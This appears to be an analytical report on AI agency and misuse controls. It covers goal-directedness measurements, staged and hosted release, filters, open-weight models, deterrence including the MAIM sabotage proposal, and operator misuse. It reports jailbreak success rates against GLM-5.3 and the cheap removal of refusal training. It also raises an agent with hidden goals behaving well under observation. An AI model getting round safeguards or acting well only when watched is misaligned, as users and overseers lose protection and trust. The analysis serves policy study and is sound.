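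MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. They also extend the method to cases where the goal is unknown. Their example is a content recommender, which most people would consider a tool, suspected of changing its users' preferences. An investigator could calculate whether assuming that it is steering those preferences makes it possible to predict its recommendations.

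However, a low score does not show that a system is a tool. The score covers only the outcomes the investigator thinks to examine, so a recommender that strongly pursues something else would look harmless. The score also measures evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, and an easy goal provides little because many ways of behaving would reach it. In a small simulated world, a perfectly competent program's score fell as the researchers enlarged the target area. Any system that behaves predictably can also get the maximum score for "producing exactly the outputs it produces", so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. Calculating the score also requires running other strategies in the same environment, which outsiders can seldom do with a commercial product.

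### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something narrower, which is how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that somebody has given it. Their score is

*(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)*

A model scores 2/3 if it builds a 17 cm tower when random stacking would reach 15 cm and using all its skill would reach 18 cm. The researchers estimated how high a model could build using all its skill by testing each skill separately and simulating what the skills would achieve together.

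Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted tasks with up to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could, using a measuring tool with random errors, so it made sense to measure each block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead after one reading per block and built a tower that was not the tallest possible. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it up to its estimated full ability.

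Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The finding that goal-directedness is distinct from skill is more lasting. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the others when it also had to work out the arrangement. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property. But it measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model that stops early might have no other aim, or its developers might have trained it to keep answers short.

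Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way through simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

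Behaviour alone cannot show whether the model had a second goal, tended to treat keys as important or just understood the maze poorly. The researchers therefore trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. This is better evidence that the model was pursuing a goal than its success at the maze, but it does not prove that the map caused the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues also point out that a system with unintended goals might behave well whenever that was useful to it, so a regulator could not rely on behavioural tests alone.

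### Whether a regulator could use the boundary

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent that a law could copy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions. Under the broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes thermostats because it requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour beforehand.

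Scales of autonomy also differ in what they measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them into those that grade the agent's performance, its role in working with the user, or the user's role in working with it. According to this survey, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A rule based on those benchmarks would put a product in a stricter class whenever the underlying model improved, even if a person still approved every action.

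More promising proposals focus on what an inspector could see. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates agency, which increases with the tools a system can use, from autonomy, which is how far it operates without its user. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar division to regulated industries, where the law can limit agency by restricting the data and systems a program may reach, and autonomy by reserving certain decisions for people. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) adds goal persistence, which is how far a system keeps adapting its strategy to overcome obstacles. This is harder to inspect but possible to test.

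A stand-alone chat model is close to the tool end of these scales because it can only send text, and a person decides what to do with that text. But Bengio and colleagues say developers usually give such models some goal-directedness by training them to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. That training selects text for its effect on the people who rate it, so a chat model is less purely a tool than Google Maps.

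A coding assistant can be a tool or an agent. If it suggests a line and waits, the programmer decides whether to use it, as Karnofsky's user would. If the programmer lets it edit files, run tests and try again when they fail, the assistant is choosing actions for their results. The same model may work in both ways, and switching between them may take only one setting. Requiring approval before each command gives a person the chance to check it, but someone who approves hundreds of commands an hour is unlikely to examine many of them.

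A model in a scaffold is an agent even if the model has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues explain that the scaffold can put a goal into the prompt at every step, and the model then produces what a person with that goal would probably have written. A regulator who tested only the model would find a text predictor. A rule about agents would therefore have to cover the whole deployed system, including its permissions, its connected tools and any requirement for human approval. It would also have to apply to whoever assembles the system, who may be a customer unknown to the model's developer.

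## Controlling who can use a powerful tool

A developer can know who is building what with its model only if it keeps some control over the model after release. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers therefore need to back use controls with modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering the system or building their own version. A user who can edit the software can delete any rule built into it.

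Controls can apply before release, when a user signs up, when the user sends a request, over the life of an account, and when somebody tries to turn an answer into a physical object.

### Withholding and staging a release

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It first shared only the smaller versions, which it expected to write less convincing fake news. Shevlane points out that these versions were also worse at most other things, so honest users lost useful abilities too. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the whole model, and everyone else could not use it at all. Shevlane concludes that know-how of this kind has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the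 bad ones. A developer also cannot take back what it has published.

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, and instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But within five months the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities.

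Withholding the model therefore gave defenders a few months. How much those months helped depends more on how many flaws the software's owners fixed in time than on how many the defenders found.

Withholding a model also hurts defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that attackers were getting open-weight models close to the frontier while defenders could not use the best model. This is fair for the many defenders outside Glasswing, but it overstates the case, since the programme's partners had Mythos Preview.

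### Hosted access

Structured access is Shevlane's term for letting people use a model under controlled conditions, usually by hosting it on the developer's computers instead of giving out copies. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it could see what users were doing and block those who broke them. It could also change the rules, cap the number of requests or withdraw an ability that turned out to be dangerous.

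In exchange, honest users give up some privacy and independence. The developer can see their requests, can change or retire the model they rely on, and decides whether they may adapt it. Outside researchers can study the model's internals only if the developer arranges it. Shevlane suggests that the developer could run analysis programs they submit and return the results. Hosting also requires servers that an academic laboratory may not be able to afford, and it works poorly for self-driving cars, which cannot count on a constant connection.

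Hosted access also concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane answers that governments can set the rules for access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubts that open release would spread power evenly. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to make arrests. Similarly, an employee with access to AI surveillance tools could not simply decide to monitor the boss. This is a good reply for tools that work only with legal authority or large amounts of data. It is weaker for a coding model, which an individual can use as freely as a company can. Access controls also offer little protection against a government that sets the rules.

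People can still copy a hosted model by stealing its weights or by training a new model on its answers. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests to make the second method harder. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites federal investigations into this kind of copying, which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

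### Identity checks and trusted users

A quota on each account does little to stop someone with many accounts, which gives developers one reason to check who their users are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of security exploits. Z.ai announced a temporary restriction of this kind. According to KrASIA, a business news outlet, Z.ai would at first limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users.

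Identity checks let a developer offer a dangerous ability to people with a good reason to want it. A hospital's security team could test its own network with a model that the public cannot use. But a cautious developer will turn away some people whose reasons are good but hard to document, such as students and hobbyists who look for flaws in free software. The checks also fail if an approved employee turns malicious or somebody steals an approved user's login.

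### Filters and the arithmetic of rare misuse

Most services cannot vet every user in depth, so they also use filters, which are separate programs that check requests, answers or both and block or flag any that look dangerous. How useful a filter is depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

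| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest users | about 50,000 | about 9,949,900 | 9,999,900 |

About one flagged user in 527 is malicious. The filter classifies the great majority of both honest and malicious users correctly, but honest users are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the malicious users do. If the company blocked every flagged user, it would shut out about 50,000 honest people to stop 95 malicious ones. If an employee instead reviewed each case for ten minutes, it would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

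A second filter could reduce the number of cases. If it examined only the flagged users, had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would clear all but about 250 of the honest users. It would also clear about five of the 95 malicious ones, so ten would get through in total instead of five. Real filters would do worse at clearing honest users because their mistakes overlap. For example, both would probably flag a virologist with a legitimate question about a dangerous virus.

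Errors also accumulate when a filter checks each request separately. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, an honest user who sends 100 has about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. If it stops 95% of malicious requests, a user who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Whether a service can accept this depends on the harm, since five successful spammers would hardly matter but five people with working help towards a biological weapon might.

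The rates in the preceding example are invented. Fasano and colleagues tested real safeguards and found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this work through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and a model that resists simple attacks may still fail against a determined expert. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the earlier GLM-5.2 and found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, although it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

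In 2025 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that no leading company had managed to prevent misuse of its models. They saw no solution in sight, partly because language models accept such a wide range of inputs. Anthropic's result is some evidence of progress since then. But tests with attacks only estimate the equivalent of the 95% in the example. We need a separate test on ordinary requests to estimate the equivalent of the 0.5%, and so the burden on honest users.

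### Monitoring and bans

A developer that monitors whole accounts can notice patterns that a filter on single requests would miss. Ten questions about network security may each look harmless but together amount to preparation for an attack on a particular company.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the blog Virtual Uncle. The company then matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The bans show that people attempt this kind of misuse and that monitoring catches some of it. The share Anthropic caught is unknown because nobody can count the accounts it missed.

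Bans usually come after some misuse. A banned user keeps whatever the model produced, and may open another account or move to a competitor. Monitoring also exposes the private conversations of honest users, who may be asking about an illness or a legal problem, but Shevlane notes that developers can monitor use in ways that preserve privacy. A mistaken ban is harder on a business that has built its product around the model than on a casual user, who can switch to another model.

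### Laboratory skill and synthetic DNA

Someone who has instructions for making a virus still needs skill, equipment and materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI makes up for a lack of skill. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 used the internet without AI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured the help that such filters are meant to block.

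Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant either (P = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

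So few people finished that the main comparison is very imprecise. Its confidence interval ranges from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI as without it to one 2.6 times as high. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

The models are also now more than a year old. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite evidence published by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as a sign that models were already becoming more useful for such work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models exceed its baseline for PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended chemistry and biology questions. The trial is good evidence that high scores on questions do not translate directly into success in the lab. That gap could close if robots did the lab work, a possibility that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung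 also consider.

Controls on materials work regardless of which AI model a person has used. Biologists can order DNA from laboratories that print it to a given sequence, and Shevlane explains that these laboratories must screen orders to keep their products out of weapons. Screening delays honest researchers, especially those who study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines. It becomes less effective as DNA printers spread, because a laboratory with its own machine does not have to place an order. Shevlane mentions calls for manufacturers to build locks into the machines. A screen that compares orders with known dangerous sequences can also miss a new one, which a capable design program might help to create.

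Cyberattacks have no similar checkpoint. An attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, so limiting cyber misuse depends much more on controlling who can access the model.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot apply its monitoring, external filters or bans to private copies of an open-weight model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but users can undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

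Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while vetted partners tested it. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But the company cannot make people who download the model keep the screening and monitoring.

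Controls on closed models can keep an ability out of general circulation only until open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and the networks had no active defenders.

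Later measurements show a similar gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3 to closed models from six to seven months earlier. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has broadly held since July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model matches a closed one from June.

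The House committees write that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Six months is still a reasonable estimate of the lag, but it is less reassuring now because a six-month-old model can do much more damage than before.

Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. Low prices attract honest businesses as well as attackers. The House investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

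Much of the House report is about dependence on Chinese suppliers rather than misuse, but its findings matter for use controls because they show how hard it is to trace or withdraw a published model. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. A ban would impose costs on every business that has done this, without deleting criminals' copies.

It would also take away a tool that defenders use. According to an article that traeai republished, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used an earlier GLM model to secure its systems after an incident with an unreleased OpenAI model. AISI adds that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to a provider, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

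There is still little evidence of actual harm from open models. In one test, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Yet more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But a month is a short time, and victims may not know which model an attacker used. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This suggests that criminals have begun to use such models, although a skilled attacker might have been able to breach the banks without one.

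Developers can still take precautions before they publish. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of restricting whole models. Shevlane describes training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, and designing its weights so that it performs badly if anyone alters them. Leaving out a skill is more practical in biology than in cybersecurity, because most users don't need detailed knowledge of how to assemble viruses, while a model that can find security flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker. Shevlane calls control over models on users' own hardware "an uphill struggle", since a determined user can retrain the model or try to undo its protections.

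### How far these controls depend on alignment

Most of these controls do not require any progress on alignment. A company can verify a user's identity, close an account or screen a DNA order without knowing anything about a model's aims. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count training a model to refuse dangerous requests as part of alignment, since developers use the same methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A model that reliably refused such requests would be aligned in that one respect. Current models are only partly aligned in this way, because a small amount of further training can overwrite their refusals, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung liken to "a shallow behavioral gloss".

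An external filter can block a dangerous answer even if the model would give it to anyone. The filter's designers still have to specify what counts as dangerous, and if they train it on badly chosen examples, it will block the wrong things. This is a limited alignment-type problem, like defining what counts as an attack for an active shield.

Other parts of the same training can make use controls more necessary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training a model to be more helpful and honest also makes it more useful to malicious users, while training it to be harmless counteracts this. They also think that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed in most cases, whereas a system without goals cannot try. In their view, making advanced AI less agentic reduces the risk of misalignment but increases the risk of misuse. A tool without goals can still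 be trained to refuse harmful requests, but it will not notice or resist when someone with its weights trains those refusals away.

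## Deterring misuse by individuals, states and operators

Some people who mean harm will get hold of a powerful tool whatever the access rules are. Deterrence tries to persuade them not to use it, and it works on an actor when

*chance of identification × chance of punishment once identified × penalty > expected gain*

Suppose a criminal expects to steal $50,000 with an AI hacking tool. If the police identify one such thief in five and the courts punish half of those, the chance of punishment is one in ten. To deter the thief, the penalty must therefore seem worse to them than losing $500,000. If the police identified two in five, a penalty half as severe would be enough. A smaller penalty would deter someone who dislikes risk, while a gambler might be deterred only by a larger one.

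The actor also has to believe the threat. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. They include a clear line that the deterrer can monitor, the means and the will to carry out the threat, and an opponent who responds to gains and losses. Abecassis also distinguishes punishment, which leaves the offender worse off even if the act succeeds, from denial, which lowers the expected gain by making the act likely to fail.

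### Attribution without deterrence

Penalties do little to deter anonymous criminals because the police seldom identify them. AI may make hiding easier. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that attackers could use AI to imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, and that a swarm of autonomous programs might have no clear operator to punish.

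A state under sanctions can be hard to deter even when everyone knows what it did. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reports that the theft took only minutes and calls it the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea two days later. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that US authorities had already linked the same hacking campaign, known as TraderTraitor, to earlier thefts.

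If the FBI is right, North Korea was almost certain to be identified. To outweigh the gain, a penalty would have had to cost its government more than $6.3 billion if it was sure to be carried out, or more than $12.6 billion if the chance was even. Sanctions already restrict the country's trade, so other governments have less left to restrict. They could threaten force, but few would risk a war with a nuclear-armed state over stolen cryptocurrency.

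The FBI turned to denial instead, publishing the thieves' wallet addresses and urging companies to block them. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how the thieves meanwhile spent days moving the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. Every dollar they cannot cash reduces what they can expect to gain from the next theft. Earlier attributions did not stop this group, but a single case cannot show how many attacks deterrence prevents, since attacks that never happen leave no record.

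Attribution is even less useful against someone who wants destruction for its own sake and does not expect to survive it, because no court can threaten them with anything worse than the death they have already accepted.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) holds that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's three features of that condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts. Countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to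 destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

The number of such people matters less if few of them have the means. Suppose 1,000 people or groups are capable of a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting one and succeeding. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

*in one year: 1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%*

*in ten years: 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%*

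If deterrence worked perfectly on 900 of the 1,000 actors, the ten-year risk would still be about 9.5%. Getting it below 1% would mean reducing the undeterred actors from 100 to ten. A tool that gave 10,000 actors the same ability would raise the risk to 63% in a single year. These figures are invented, and they assume that the actors behave independently. That may not hold, because a first attack might inspire imitators or lead governments to clamp down on everyone else.

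Bostrom's own illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Nielsen, a physicist, points out that energy accounts for little of their cost. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. We are protected because nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium.

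Nielsen calls a cheap, simple and immensely destructive method a "recipe for ruin" and thinks people could live beside one without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen, so once they understood the chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight. (Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly.)

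Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy to cause deliberately even though it has never happened by accident. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "friendly world hypothesis", in which capabilities that make ruin easy are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he considers it an open question which is right.

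The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that planning around unlikely extremes produces bad policy. The lack of such data is a good reason to doubt that the danger is growing steadily, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery. Data on bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima.

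Because nobody can deter the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom turns to prevention. He proposes policing effective enough to stop almost anyone who begins preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to stop states from doing so. At the extreme, everybody would wear a monitored "freedom tag". Nielsen finds this close to Orwell and suspects there are alternatives. But he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He thinks there is room for improvement because most surveillance bodies have had little outside oversight and no competition, but he does not offer a design. Whoever ran such a system would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

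### Deterrence between states

States are easier to deter than the apocalyptic residual because their leaders usually want their countries to survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this desire to survive to prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under its proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it is finished. They might start by secretly degrading a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. According to the paper, rivals would act because they would be in danger whether the leading country kept control of its superintelligence or lost it.

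The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

*threshold = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is a fixed cost of striking. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when victory is worth more than about 122. With a 10% chance, victory must be worth more than 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike lower *π*, so both sides can wait safely.

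A country that loses a race to superintelligence could not retaliate in this way. In the paper's model, the winner dominates everyone if its AI is aligned with it, and everyone suffers if the AI is not aligned. MAIM therefore relies on preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare it to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who carried it out. But the saboteur still has to find the right project and act at the right moment.

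Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is difficult. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and start a conflict by mistake. They might also count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Wildeford and Delaney add that progress comes in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war.

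Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a usable line is the point when a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without people. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, leaving time for sabotage. Abecassis considers a much faster transition plausible and thinks waiting for this point leaves little margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a cyberattack that causes a national blackout is much easier to notice than a breakthrough inside a laboratory.

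Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis, and an AI developer can restore a saved copy of a damaged model. If a government values superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 10, sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the project not worth starting. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or suffers a successful attack, so it may as well continue and risk the attack.

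Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because they would force it to spend money on protection and could push it towards less dangerous methods. They also think current projects are vulnerable, since the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

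Such threats may not be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that the two countries would watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Rivals would indeed fear each other anyway, but a declared policy of preemption could make leaders quicker to act on that fear.

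Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up in AI development and make themselves harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of restricting AI progress. The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so that no country could ever disarm the rest. If he is wrong, a promise not to interfere could leave a country defenceless.

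MAIM also offers no protection against a small group with an open-weight model, because such a group has no large data centre to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with measures to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading.

### When the operator is the misuser

An operator is whoever runs a system and can change it, usually the developer but possibly a government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why progress on alignment could make misuse by operators easier. A person who wants to seize power with an AI needs it to carry out a long plan. A badly misaligned system might abandon the plan to pursue something else, which could be disastrous but would not put that person in charge.

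Many techniques for making a model obedient work for any goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and the raters could reward honest answers or effective propaganda. With representation engineering, a developer can find the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen or weaken it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a method where a model supplies the feedback instead of people, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

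The risk of misuse also depends on whose goals the system serves. If it served everyone whose interests count morally, it would leave nobody out, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment does not increase misuse by definition. But in practice, an operator could use the same alignment techniques to retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

They also distinguish static alignment, in which the system's goals match people's goals at one time, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as people change. If a president took office as a democrat and later decided to imprison the opposition, a dynamically aligned system would help with the arrests, while a statically aligned one might continue to serve the president's earlier goals. But the statically aligned system might also resist a policy change that everyone had good reasons to want. Safety researchers often aim for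 corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system's goals. This would help them repair a mistake, but also help a new owner put the system to a different use.

An official ordered to plan a massacre can refuse, resign or tell a journalist, whereas an AI tool refuses only if its operator has left its refusals in place. An AI agent might resist, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that people will want to buy an assistant that resists. They also worry that training could partly succeed, making an agent controllable enough to be useful to a criminal but not good at recognising and resisting criminal orders.

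Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is inevitable. Limiting a system's goals in time and scope might make it less likely to seek power without making it more useful to a dictator. Research on robustness, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, could make it harder for users to bypass a model's safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques and call their conclusions speculative.

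The most extreme form of operator misuse is a seizure of power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI might have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". Such people could take control secretly or manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and informers, some of whom may refuse orders. Machines that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle.

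No one has taken over a country this way, and the argument is about systems much more capable than people. The operator of a weaker system would still need many human helpers. But power can concentrate without a coup. Nielsen is uneasy that even technical solutions to technological dangers transfer power to the people who build and understand the technology.

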